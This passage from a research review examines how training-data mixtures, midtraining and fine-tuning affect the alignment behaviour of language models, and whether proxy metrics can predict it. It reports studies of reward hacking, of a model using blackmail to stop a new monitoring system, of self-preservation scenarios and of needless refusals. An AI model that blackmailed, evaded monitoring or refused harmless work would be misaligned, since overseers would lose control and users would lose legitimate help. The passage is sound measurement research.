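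| Harmful actions (%) | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 68 | 54 |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning, no midtraining | 48 | 14 |
| Midtraining and fine-tuning | 5 | 7 |

Midtraining without the matching conversations fell far short of these results. Models with midtraining needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples to reach the same result. On Qwen3, though, fine-tuning on written reasoning alone caught up when there were enough examples. The effect of midtraining can therefore depend on both the amount and the content of the post-training that follows.

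#### How a few examples can override midtraining

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) used an invented world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models trained on documents about clerks who follow a charter of rules that ignore price, and others on documents about clerks who choose the cheapest crew. All the models were then fine-tuned on 8,192 assignments for which both approaches give the same answer. On assignments where the two approaches give different answers, a 110-billion-parameter model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and one trained on the price documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

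The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that contradicted the midtraining. After this change, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the price model chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time. The effect is less surprising given that the other 98% of the examples fit both approaches, so every example that could distinguish them contradicted the midtraining.

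A partial reproduction of the model spec experiment is a harder test, because its remaining fine-tuning examples support the midtraining. On Qwen2.5, replacing 2% of the examples raised the rate of harmful actions from 6% to 31% with midtraining, and from 44% to 65% without it. Midtraining still helped, but a small change in the fine-tuning data had a large effect.

The charter model's behaviour moved by 77 points after the 2% replacement, but its knowledge of the charter and the rate at which it endorsed the charter in conversation hardly changed. A regression fitted to models' descriptions of their own values would not have detected the change in behaviour.

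Midtraining had a weaker effect on rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. When fine-tuning covered five of the charter's seven clauses, charter documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the 110-billion-parameter model, and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. The effect also depended on the post-training method. In a 26-billion-parameter model, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points when the model was then trained with supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points when it was then trained with reinforcement learning on the same task.

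#### Testing for an interaction

Baines and colleagues also measured whether midtraining changes the effect of fine-tuning or merely adds to it. For a trait *T*, with M for midtraining and F for fine-tuning, they calculate

T(M and F) − T(F only) − T(M only) + T(neither).

The interaction is zero if the two effects add up, and positive if they reinforce each other. The tests used a toy experiment from Li, Wichers and colleagues, in which models read that either affordability or American culture is the reason for preferring certain cheeses, then learn to prefer those cheeses. The original experiment used one 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Across six models and two values, seven of the 12 interactions were significantly positive and five were indistinguishable from zero. The Llama model had a clear interaction for American culture (+0.16) and none for affordability (−0.04). Most of these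 experiments used a single seed, so some of the inconsistency could be noise.

### Why the results differ

The four studies of midtraining documents differ in at least three ways that could explain their results.

| Study | Document tokens | Later training on matching behaviour | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | 0.5–5.5 billion | Partly (safety examples on other subjects) | Multiple choice |
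| OpenAI | 0.34 billion | None | Multiple choice, chat and agentic tasks |
| Li, Wichers and colleagues | 0.04 billion | Yes | Agentic tasks |
| Baines and colleagues | 0.19 billion in the main comparison | Ambiguous, matching or conflicting | The task used in fine-tuning |

Dose is the weakest explanation. OpenAI's documents were probably a tiny fraction of its model's pretraining data, and Lu and colleagues found almost no protection at such fractions. But Li, Wichers and colleagues found the largest effect with about an eighth as many tokens, on models already pretrained on trillions.

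Matching fine-tuning fits the evidence better. It was present where midtraining changed agentic behaviour most and absent where midtraining had no clear effect. The 2% experiments, which varied the fine-tuning data but kept the midtraining fixed, also support this explanation.

Similarity between the documents and the test probably matters too. The effects OpenAI found faded as its tests moved away from the scenarios in the documents. The agentic test in *Model Spec Midtraining* is about self-preservation, which the spec discusses, so it is not a clear counterexample even though its form is very different from that of the documents.

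Reinforcement learning has no consistent effect. It reduced the influence of midtraining in the charter experiment but left the protection of refusals intact in Lu and colleagues' experiment. One possible reason is that the charter models practised the decision that researchers later tested, whereas Lu and colleagues' models practised arithmetic, which is unrelated to refusal. To separate these explanations, researchers could repeat OpenAI's experiment with and without matching safety examples, keeping the documents and the reinforcement learning the same.

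### Which stage a regression should measure

A regression meant to predict an assistant's behaviour should use rates measured after the full post-training recipe. Measuring earlier takes less compute, but testing base models would have ranked the mixtures in the wrong order, both for the misalignment documents and for toxicity in the 4chan sweep. Testing after supervised fine-tuning would have missed the protective effect of refusals.

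Based on the GPU-hours per run that Chang and colleagues reported, post-training a swarm of 38 one-billion-parameter models would add only roughly 1,100 GPU-hours to the 28,000 needed for pretraining. If the developer later changes the post-training recipe, it can post-train the saved base models again and refit the regression without repeating the pretraining.

A single regression can also cover two recipes. Let *z* be 0 for one and 1 for the other:

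logit(p) = α + Σₘ βₘwₘ + δz + Σₘ γₘwₘz.

Here δ is the overall effect of changing the recipe, and γₘ is how much the change alters the effect of domain *m*. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, replacing web text with safety text in the final window changes the log-odds of refusal by about −0.13 after supervised fine-tuning and +0.29 after DPO, so γ is about 0.42. Without the γ terms, the predicted effect of safety text would be the same at both stages. Including them nearly doubles the number of coefficients, so it is more practical to fit one recipe well and use a few models to check whether the fit holds for another.

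Some finished models will refuse nearly all harmful requests, which leaves almost no variation to fit. Developers can then use harder prompts or, as Maini and colleagues did, test the models after a further round of fine-tuning on harmless data. This second test is worth running anyway if customers will fine-tune the model themselves. Testing each model after every stage also shows where in training the mixtures start to produce different behaviour.

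A result from small models may not hold for a large one, even when developers use the right stage. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) used midtraining to limit how far bad behaviour spreads from later training. The method worked in a 120-billion-parameter model, but not reliably in models of 30 billion and 550 billion parameters from the same family. A developer would therefore need to post-train at least a few larger models on different mixtures before trusting a regression fitted to small ones.

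## Fine-tuning mixtures as a cheaper test of direct prediction

Fine-tuning takes so little compute that researchers can train models on dozens of mixtures, fit a regression to the results, and test it on held-out mixtures. In *A Helps B While B Hurts A* (Siboni and Rostami, 2026), 24 fine-tuning runs of a 32-billion-parameter model took about 22 GPU-hours. Pretraining 38 one-billion-parameter models would take more than a thousand times as many GPU-hours. No known study has fitted a regression of a safety outcome on the proportions of a fine-tuning set and then predicted that outcome for new mixtures, but several come close.

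### Predictions recorded before the test runs

Siboni and Rostami predicted accuracy, not behaviour, but their test is unusually strict. They generated eight types of exercise from 110 neuroscience papers, including definitions, critiques of methods, and questions that require combining several facts. Each model trained on 6,000 examples, divided equally among one to six types, and then took a test on a type it had not trained on. The regression was

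accuracy = μ + Σₛ βₛzₛ,

where zₛ is 1 if the mixture includes source *s* and 0 if it does not. On unseen mixtures, it explained 77% of the variance in accuracy for Qwen3-32B and 75% for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

They then used the coefficients to choose a mixture for each test, keeping only the sources that seemed to help. Before training, they recorded a prediction of how much better each chosen mixture would do than an equal mix of all seven sources. The 54 test runs covered nine combinations of model, corpus and test, with two mixtures and three seeds each. In one combination the method kept all seven sources and so predicted no change, which left eight combinations to check.

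| Prediction method | Mean absolute error (points) |
|---|---|
| One coefficient per source | 2.31 |
| Best constant, chosen after seeing the results | 4.80 |
| No effect of the mixture | 6.20 |
| Quadratic in the number of sources | 9.20 |
| Linear in the number of sources | 9.31 |

The last two methods did worse than predicting no effect because they used only the number of sources, not which ones. Suppose six sources each add 2 points and a seventh subtracts 9. The average source adds 0.4 points, so a line fitted to the number of sources slopes upward and predicts a small loss from dropping the seventh, but dropping it would gain 9 points. Much the same happened in the experiment. Adding a source helped on average, and every chosen mixture had fewer sources than the equal mix, so the linear fit predicted a loss for all eight. Six of the eight mixtures improved, by up to 14 points, and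 most of the improvement came from dropping one harmful source.

A regression on mixture weights avoids this mistake because it gives each domain its own coefficient, but the result is still a reason not to summarise a mixture by a single number, such as its total share of "safety data". Choosing sources by their similarity to the test was also unreliable, and scored 3 to 10 points below the regression's choice on the critiques and the fact-combining questions. Lu and colleagues similarly found that discussions of how AI should behave did little to protect refusals.

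The coefficients are a poor guide to the effect of dose because the regression records only whether a source was included. It treats a source the same whether it made up half of a two-source mixture or a sixth of a six-source one, so it could not predict the effect of raising safety discussions from 1% to 3%. Siboni and Rostami also measured accuracy as similarity to an answer written by GPT-5-mini, so some of the effects could reflect the format of the replies. When they counted only single-sentence answers, two of the effects disappeared or reversed.

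### A regression on refusal, but for merged models

The closest thing to a mixture regression for refusal blends models instead of data. Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo (2026), in *SLIM*, took eight fine-tuned versions of the same base model and averaged their parameters in different proportions. As with mixture weights, the proportions λ are non-negative and sum to one. They predicted each score with a quadratic,

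r(λ) = Σᵢ βᵢλᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ βᵢⱼλᵢλⱼ.

With eight models, the formula has 36 coefficients, which they calculated from the scores of the eight models and of the 28 equal blends of two. For example, if two models refuse 70% and 10% of harmful requests and their equal blend refuses 60%, their interaction coefficient is 4 × 60 − 2 × 70 − 2 × 10 = 80. The formula predicts that a 3:1 blend of the first and second models refuses 70%.

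The researchers tested the predictions on 150 new blends of all eight models, and then on the blend with the best predicted average over five domains, including refusal of harmful requests.

| Refusal of harmful requests | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, 150 new blends | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Mean absolute error (points) | 9.2 | 4.4 |
| Range of the middle half of measured rates (points) | 47.2 | 19.9 |
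| Predicted rate for the chosen blend (%) | 96.0 | 79.1 |
| Measured rate for the chosen blend (%) | 84.4 | 81.3 |
| Highest rate of any single model (%) | 75.6 | 71.6 |

The predicted rankings are excellent, but the predicted rates are not accurate enough to check whether a blend meets a fixed standard. A developer who required Gemma to refuse 90% of harmful requests and relied on these predictions would have approved a blend that refused 84%.

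Both chosen blends refused more than any of the models in them. A regression that is linear in the proportions can't predict this, even on the log-odds scale, because it always predicts the highest value for a single unblended model. If training data combine in the same way, the logistic regression recommended earlier would need interaction terms for at least some pairs of domains. Whether they do is very uncertain, because averaging the parameters of separately trained models differs from training one model on all their data.

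### Harmful advice at doses from 0% to 100%

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained models on the same 6,000 medical questions and varied only the share of subtly harmful answers. The main test, which was unrelated to medicine, measured how often each model turned down resources, access or influence that its task did not require. It used 30 questions, each in six wordings. The table shows how much that rate changed compared with a model trained only on correct answers.

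| Harmful answers (% of training set) | 25 | 50 | 75 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off (points) | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (points) | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

As the share of harmful data rose, the same Qwen models gave the aligned reply steadily less often when they answered directly, but when they reasoned first, the rate dropped suddenly above 75%. Without reasoning, results at low shares of harmful data predict those at high shares fairly well. The model trained on correct answers gave the aligned reply 87.8% of the time. For fully harmful data, a straight line in log-odds fitted to the results at 0%, 25% and 50% predicts a rate of 51%, and a straight line in the raw percentages predicts 59%. The measured rate was 45%. With reasoning, a straight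 line fitted to the results up to 75% predicts a fall of less than 2 points at 100%, but the measured fall was 12 points.

Measuring a rate near 100% does not fully explain the sudden drop. Reasoning raised the aligned rate of the model trained on correct answers to 96.6%, which leaves less room for differences to show. But if reasoning had simply added a constant to every model's log-odds, the model trained on 75% harmful data would have scored about 84%. It scored about 95%, so reasoning must have counteracted the harmful training in some other way. Just 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the fall at this dose from 21 points to 5.

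*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) also describes a late threshold, with GPT-4o becoming noticeably misaligned only when more than 75% of its fine-tuning answers were wrong. But elsewhere the paper describes large increases in dangerous replies when 10–25% of the answers were wrong, so it is weak evidence for a late threshold.

A regression on behaviour therefore has to fix the test conditions as well as the prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives another example, using models trained on recipes of which 10–30% were for poisonous fish dishes. The models showed little misalignment on standard questions, but they gave misaligned replies when the prompts contained cues related to the harmful recipes, and did so more often when the harmful share was larger.

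#### Seed spread and the choice of baseline

Kaplan repeated only a few doses with a second seed. With reasoning on, Qwen's rate fell by 1.2 and 2.3 points in the two runs at a dose of 75%, and by 12.1 and 12.4 points at 100%. Llama's two runs at 100% also agreed within their margins of error. This is encouraging, but two runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably, and Qwen's rates with reasoning on are so close to the maximum that they can't vary much between seeds. Readings of traits from the models' internal activations varied more, differing between seeds by 2–22% of the full shift.

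Even fine-tuning on correct advice reduced refusals of harmful requests, by 19 points in Llama and by 31 points in Qwen with reasoning off, although these figures come from only 35 requests. Anyone who compared the models trained on harmful answers with the original model would have wrongly attributed some of this loss to those answers. A regression therefore needs runs with the same amount of training but none of the suspect data.

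### General data in a safety fine-tuning set

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) varied the share of general instructions in the safety training of a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. The developers trained one version of the model at each of six shares, from 10% to 60%, and counted refusals on 16 harmful and 34 harmless prompts.

| General data (%) | 10 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
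|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused (of 16) | 16 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 15 |
| Harmless prompts refused (of 34) | 11 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The fall in needless refusals from 11 to 2 is probably real. The rise at 60% could easily be noise, as Menezes and colleagues acknowledge. The small changes in refusals of harmful prompts could easily be noise too, since even 16 refusals out of 16 are compatible with a true rate as low as 81%.

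The released model is almost a repeat of the 50% run. It was trained on the same numbers of refusal and helpfulness examples, with 48.3% general data. On tests of the same size, it refused 15 harmful and 4 harmless prompts, compared with 14 and 2 in the 50% run. That difference of two harmless prompts is as large as the difference between the 50% and 60% runs, even though the two mixtures were nearly identical. The curve is good evidence that too little general data causes needless refusals, but with only one run at each share, it can't show which share is best.

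The amount of training also grew with the dose. The developers kept 1,539 refusal examples and 280 helpfulness examples in every set and added general data, so the total grew from about 2,000 examples to about 4,500. Some of the improvement could come from longer training. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) has the same complication, because it combined 4,000 safety examples with 4,000 to 20,000 general ones. It found that more general data preserved capabilities but reduced the gain in safety.

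#### Why one coefficient for safety data may not be enough

More safety data does not always make a model safer. In *GR-SAP* (2026), making safety data 10% of a mathematics fine-tuning set lowered an OLMo 2 model's harmfulness score on jailbreak prompts from 2.94% to 1.67%. But as the share approached 30%, the score usually rose again. For a Llama 3 model, the score rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. Toxicity after DPO had a similar turning point in the 4chan sweep.

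The source of the safety data matters too. *DataRx* (2026) found that a small amount of safety data from the Aegis dataset greatly reduced successful attacks, while adding more data from the BeaverTails dataset made models less safe. Grouping both datasets into one "safety" domain would average their opposite effects.

These studies measured several mixtures and picked a good one, but they did not fit a formula to predict how unmeasured mixtures would perform. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tested a full grid of 15 combinations of safety examples and examples that discourage needless refusals, and used the results to choose 1,200 of each. Researchers could fit a small regression to a grid like this and hold out a few combinations to test it.

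### Synthetic documents diluted with ordinary text

Diluting a source should weaken any behaviour that depends on that source's share, but Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found no such weakening. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on synthetic documents that present reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable. They hoped this would stop the model from becoming more broadly misaligned when it later learned to reward hack. Instead, the documents made the model more misaligned before that later training began.

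In the main experiment, half of the documents were synthetic and half were ordinary web text. Raising the ordinary share to 90% and then 99% cut the synthetic documents from about 56,000 to 11,000 and then 1,500, but misalignment rose slightly.

Plausibly, 1,500 documents, or about 5 million tokens, are already enough for the full effect. That would fit the poisoning experiments of Souly and colleagues, in which the number of documents mattered more than their share of the training data. All three mixtures would then be past the point where adding documents increases the effect, and measuring how the effect grows would take much smaller doses.

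The increase may also be due to the measure itself. Nearly all of the increase came from one scenario, in which the model can use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. At 50% dilution, the rate of misalignment in this scenario rose from almost zero to about 90%, while the average of the other measures rose only from 0.27 to 0.30. Training a model on ordinary text alone would help show whether the synthetic documents caused the jump.

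### How far fine-tuning resembles pretraining

Fine-tuning starts from a model that already has knowledge and behaviours, so a coefficient describes a change to that model and may not apply to another. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) trained two models on sets with 95% harmless requests and 5% refusals. ALLaM then refused 92.4% of harmful prompts and 17.7% of harmless ones, while Fanar refused 79.0% and 8.6%. Siboni and Rostami's coefficients transferred better, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.92 between Qwen3 models of different sizes, but they predict accuracy rather than refusal.

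Fine-tuning can also fail to break associations a model already has. Jose and Stastny taught a model a new link between reward hacking and judging actions by their consequences, and this link shaped how later training generalised. But they could not break the link between reward hacking and misalignment, which the model had presumably learned in pretraining. A data source that seems to have no effect in fine-tuning might therefore have a large effect in pretraining, when such links first form.

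A few thousand examples hardly compete for a model's capacity, so fine-tuning would probably not reproduce the thresholds that Gu and colleagues found for biographies. Fine-tuning also leaves out the differences between pretraining runs that Chang and colleagues measured, because all the models start from the same checkpoint. A fine-tuning sweep will therefore make the predictions look more reliable than they would be for newly pretrained models.

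Fine-tuning also comes last, which pushes in the opposite direction because researchers usually test the model before any later training can weaken the effect. Siboni and Rostami found that rearranging the same examples within fine-tuning could change accuracy when the mixture included a harmful source. Timing across training stages can reverse an effect, as it did for the misalignment documents of Tice and colleagues. A fine-tuning sweep would probably have predicted the harm these documents did when added late in training, but not the benefit of spreading them throughout.

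## Proxy metrics based on the probability of answers

Proxy metrics save compute by replacing the behaviour with something easier to measure, most often the probability that a model gives to a prewritten answer. Calculating this probability takes one pass through the model, with no replies to generate or classify. The probability also differs measurably between small models whose test scores are all close to chance, which is why Chen and colleagues used it to choose the Olmo 3 mix. Most of the evidence that it works concerns capabilities, and four tests help to judge whether it could work for behaviour.

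### Four tests of a proxy metric

The spread test requires a metric to vary more between mixtures than between training runs on the same mixture. Refusal rates themselves barely pass, since they varied about as much between runs as between data recipes in the models of Chang and colleagues. The ranking test requires the metric to put new mixtures in the same order as the outcome does. The sufficiency test requires mixtures with the same metric value to produce the same behaviour, so that knowing the mixture adds nothing to the prediction. The persistence test requires the metric's value in a base model to still predict the outcome after post-training.

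The sufficiency test comes from medicine, where researchers often measure a quick surrogate endpoint instead of the outcome that matters to patients. For example, *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* examines whether multiple sclerosis relapses in the first year can stand in for lasting disability at two years. If they can, treated and untreated patients with the same relapses should face the same risk of disability. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, trace the criterion to a 1989 paper by Prentice, which requires the outcome to depend on the surrogate but, once the surrogate is known, not on the treatment.

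For data mixtures, the treatment is the vector of weights. Adding the proxy's value for run *j*, Sⱼ, to the logistic regression from earlier gives

logit(pᵢⱼ) = α + γSⱼ + Σₘ βₘwⱼₘ + aᵢ + bⱼ.

The proxy is sufficient if γ is nonzero and every βₘ is zero. Validation loss is not sufficient for capabilities, because Mayilvahanan and colleagues' models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 had the same average loss but very different losses on exam questions.

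Showing that a coefficient is zero takes a lot of data. A single clinical trial usually lacks the statistical power, according to *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, and a swarm of a few dozen models probably would too. Medical statisticians therefore also compare many trials to see how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. The equivalent here is to plot the change in the proxy against the change in behaviour for many pairs of mixtures. The plot would also show what Weir and Taylor call the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest change in the surrogate that justifies predicting a change in the outcome.

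### Ranking 25 corpora with small models

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) built the DataDecide suite, which Chang and colleagues later used to study refusal, to test whether small models can be used to rank pretraining corpora. They trained models on 25 corpora at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds each. They measured decision accuracy, the share of the 300 pairs of corpora that small models rank in the same order as the 1-billion-parameter models do. Guessing would score 50%. Ranking corpora by the average accuracy of 150-million-parameter models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks gave the right order for about 80% of pairs. None of eight scaling-law methods did better for the same compute.

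They also tried several metrics based on the probabilities of the answers. The table shows how these work on one question with four options, using invented numbers. Mixture B contains more text about the subject, which doubles the probability of every option.

| | Mixture A | Mixture B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Total probability of all four options | 0.10 | 0.20 |
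| Correct answer's share of that total | 20% | 20% |
| Margin over the likeliest wrong answer | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Accuracy (is the correct answer the likeliest?) | No | No |

At most small scales, the probability of the correct answer and the total probability of all options ranked the corpora at least as well as any other metric, including accuracy. On several benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, these two metrics correctly ordered more than 80% of pairs of corpora using 0.01% of the target model's compute. When the small models' compute was within a factor of ten of the target's, accuracy and the metrics that penalise wrong answers tended to overtake them.

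The total also rises when wrong answers become more likely, so it is surprising that it works as a proxy. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it reflects how much text about the subject a model was trained on. This is a useful signal for capabilities, since a model trained on more biology text will probably be better at biology. It would be much less useful for propensities, because training on more text about deception need not make a model more or less deceptive.

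#### Signal and noise

Heineman and colleagues used the same suite to study what makes a benchmark reliable. They define signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores, and noise as the standard deviation of scores over the last few checkpoints of a run, both divided by the average score. The ratio of signal to noise predicted decision accuracy, with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks, though neither measure did so on its own. The ratio is a fairly good guide to decision accuracy and can be calculated from the small models alone.

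Replacing a benchmark's usual score with the bits per byte (BPB) of its correct answers raised decision accuracy on 90% of benchmarks. The table shows some of the results when models of 150 million parameters were used to predict the ranking at one billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, BPB | Decision accuracy, usual score (%) | Decision accuracy, BPB (%) |
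|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0 | 92.0 |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3 | 95.3 |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3 | 72.7 |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74.3 | 95.7 |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0 | 90.0 |
| Average of 30 tasks | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77.0 | 83.7 |

These figures are less impressive than they look, because decision accuracy is defined with the same metric at both sizes. The 90.0% for Minerva MATH therefore seems to mean that BPB in small models predicts BPB in larger ones. When Magnusson and colleagues used small models' probability of the correct answer to predict larger models' accuracy on Minerva MATH and another mathematics benchmark, it did hardly better than guessing. Decision accuracy exceeded 80% only when the probability of the correct answer was also the target. Models with one billion parameters solve few of these problems, so the accuracy ranking may itself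 be mostly noise. Still, the same mistake would be easy to make with behaviour, because a small model's preference for an aligned answer could predict a large model's preference for that answer without predicting how the large model behaves.

### Scoring an expert's reasoning

A benchmark's official answer can be a poor reference text, because it may be very short or contain formatting that is rare in pretraining data. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with reasoning written by a much stronger model. The paper's metric, rBridge, is the small model's loss on that reasoning, with more weight on tokens the stronger model was confident about. With rBridge, models with fewer than 100 million parameters ranked the DataDecide corpora with up to 80.8% decision accuracy on two benchmarks. Other metrics needed at least 100 times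 as much compute to do as well.

They also followed models trained on a single corpus as training grew from 250 billion to 3.75 trillion tokens, and used a one-billion-parameter model to predict a 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy. The table shows the share of variation (R²) each metric explained in the data used for fitting, averaged over reasoning benchmarks.

| Metric in the small model | Large base model | Large model after supervised fine-tuning |
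|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Loss on the expert's reasoning | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| rBridge | 0.87 | 0.85 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the choice of reference text rather than the weights. The last column is encouraging for the persistence test, but only the amount of training varied. More training tends to improve a model both before and after fine-tuning, so this is a much easier test than predicting the effect of a different mixture.

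Koh and colleagues also applied the curves fitted to this corpus to a second one, which comes close to testing sufficiency. If rBridge captured everything that matters about the data, the same curve would fit both corpora. On four of five benchmarks, the predictions for a seven-billion-parameter model were within 1.5 points of its measured accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, the curve predicted 54.3% but the model scored 44.6%, so the corpus apparently affected accuracy on that benchmark in a way that rBridge did not capture.

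#### Eighty metrics from one pass

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) calculated 80 metrics from each pass over an expert's solution. They combined ten measures, such as whether the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely, with eight ways of weighting tokens. This top-five measure, with more weight on common tokens, ranked the DataDecide corpora best. It ranked more than 85% of pairs correctly with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. Direct testing on the benchmarks needed roughly 10,000 times as much compute to match it. However, they seem to have picked the best of the 80 metrics using the same 25 corpora, so it would probably do slightly worse on new ones.

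Patel and colleagues also ranked 18 finished reasoning models from six families on benchmarks they had not used to choose the metric. The average rank correlation with accuracy was 0.36 for ordinary loss on web text, 0.33 for rBridge, 0.54 for the best single metric and 0.81 for a weighted combination. A metric that works for ranking corpora can therefore fail at ranking finished models. The combination's success is not evidence that differences from pretraining persist through post-training, because they measured both the proxy and the outcome after post-training.

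#### Predictions that have to survive fine-tuning

Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, tested persistence more directly. They made 50 versions of a one-billion-parameter model by varying its data and training objective, fine-tuned each on three kinds of task, and checked whether measurements taken beforehand predicted which of two models would do better afterwards. The model with lower perplexity did better only 33–38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Few-shot scores, from prompts that include a few solved examples, were right for 70–77% of pairs when the examples involved answering questions from retrieved documents. A classifier combining five measurements was right about 75% of the time.

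The result for perplexity probably reflects differences in training objectives more than differences in data. Some versions learned to fill in missing passages instead of predicting the next token, which would raise their perplexity even if they performed better after fine-tuning. Still, even the best method got about a quarter of its predictions wrong, and it was predicting capabilities, which fine-tuning was meant to improve. Predicting refusal may well be harder, since post-training often pushes it in the opposite direction.

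### From correct answers to aligned ones

For a propensity, the reference text can be an answer that shows the behaviour, such as a refusal. A developer could measure its BPB, or compare it with an opposite answer to the same prompt:

G = ln p(aligned answer | prompt) − ln p(misaligned answer | prompt).

Suppose a prompt asks an AI system whether it would hide a mistake from its developers. An aligned and a misaligned answer are each 100 bytes long, and the model gives them log-probabilities of −60 and −66 nats, respectively. Negating these and dividing by 100 · ln 2 gives 0.87 and 0.95 bits per byte (BPB). The 6-nat gap makes the aligned answer e⁶, or about 400, times as likely, even though the scores differ by less than 0.1 BPB.

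The answers should have similar lengths, because otherwise bits per byte (BPB) and log-probability can rank them differently. If the misaligned answer were 200 bytes long with a log-probability of −100, its BPB would be 0.72, lower than the aligned answer's, even though the aligned answer would be e⁴⁰ times as likely.

The gap measures a model's preference better than the BPB of a single answer does. A mixture with more discussion of AI safety could make both answers more likely, as in the invented example with mixtures A and B. The aligned answer's BPB would then improve even if the model's preference had not changed, whereas the gap would stay the same. But the gap penalises the wrong answer, and in DataDecide metrics that do this were often weak until the models approached the target size. If propensities follow the same pattern, the BPB of a single answer would work in tiny models but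 mostly measure familiarity with the subject, while the gap would need larger and more expensive models.

### Why a gap may not match what a model writes

A model can word the same decision in many ways, but the gap compares only one wording of each decision. Suppose a model refuses 10% of the time, always with the same sentence, and complies 90% of the time, spread evenly over 1,000 wordings, so that each compliant wording has a probability of 0.09%. Comparing the refusal with any one of these gives odds of 111 to 1 in favour of refusing, although the model usually complies. In the earlier example, a log-probability of −60 corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻²⁶, so the two answers make up almost none of what the model might write.

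Averaging gaps over prompts can also mislead, because one large gap can outweigh many small ones. If the gap is +30 on one prompt and −1 on nine others, the average is +2.1, which suggests an aligned model even though the misaligned answer is more likely on nine of the ten prompts. Converting each gap to a probability before averaging would avoid this.

*Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's accuracy can differ between scored and written answers. The researchers turned the options of almost 89,000 multiple-choice questions into plain statements and checked whether 95 models gave the true statement the lowest perplexity. They also asked the same models the questions directly. Small models often did better at ranking the statements than at answering the questions, while large models did much better at answering.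 Instruction tuning greatly improved the answers of models of a given size but hardly affected their rankings.

If propensities behave the same way, the difference in probability between bare statements would miss most of the effect of post-training. Bondielli and colleagues also scored the options with the question and the other options in the prompt, and those results improved with model size much as the written answers did. A developer should therefore score complete replies to a realistic prompt instead of bare statements such as "AI systems should accept shutdown".

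The probability a model gives to an answer can also differ from the answer it reaches after reasoning. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026) compares the probability a model gives to "yes" with its answer after writing a rationale, using the same model and prompt. Across four domains, the direct probability ranked real outcomes more accurately, especially in the models trained hardest on the task. The direct probability is therefore better for forecasting events, but a forecast of the model's own behaviour has to match what the model writes after reasoning. Kaplan's fine-tuned models would be hard to predict from an answer gap because they behaved very differently with reasoning on and off.

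#### The first word of a reply

For refusal, the gap can be measured on a single token. *GradShield* (2026) uses the difference between the scores of "I", as in "I cannot", and "Sure" at the start of a reply to a harmful prompt. This difference is the log-odds of the two words, because the model uses the same divisor to turn both scores into probabilities. At first, "I" was always the most likely opening in two Llama models. During fine-tuning on a set that included harmful examples, this changed to "Sure" within 10–15 steps in Llama 3.1 and 20–25 in Llama 2. The difference in scores closely tracked the success rate of attacks.

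This score is the closest to a tested proxy for refusal, but the evidence comes from following individual models through fine-tuning. It doesn't establish whether the relationship also holds between models pretrained on different data mixtures. As with string matching, the score could change with a model's phrasing alone, since compliant answers such as "I can help with that" also begin with "I".

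#### A precedent from research on bias

Research on social bias has tested a similar idea. Many early bias metrics compared the probabilities a model gives to stereotyped and unstereotyped sentences. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) found that metrics applied to the language model itself correlated poorly with toxicity, sentiment and stereotype bias in downstream tasks. *Debiasing isn't enough!* (2022) also found weak and inconsistent correlations, which weakened further on one task after fine-tuning.

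*Bias after Prompting* (2025) used matching metrics for the pretrained model and its prompted use, and found that biases do carry over. The earlier failures may therefore come partly from mismatched metrics. For a propensity, the reference answers and the behavioural test should at least use the same prompts and the same definition of the behaviour.

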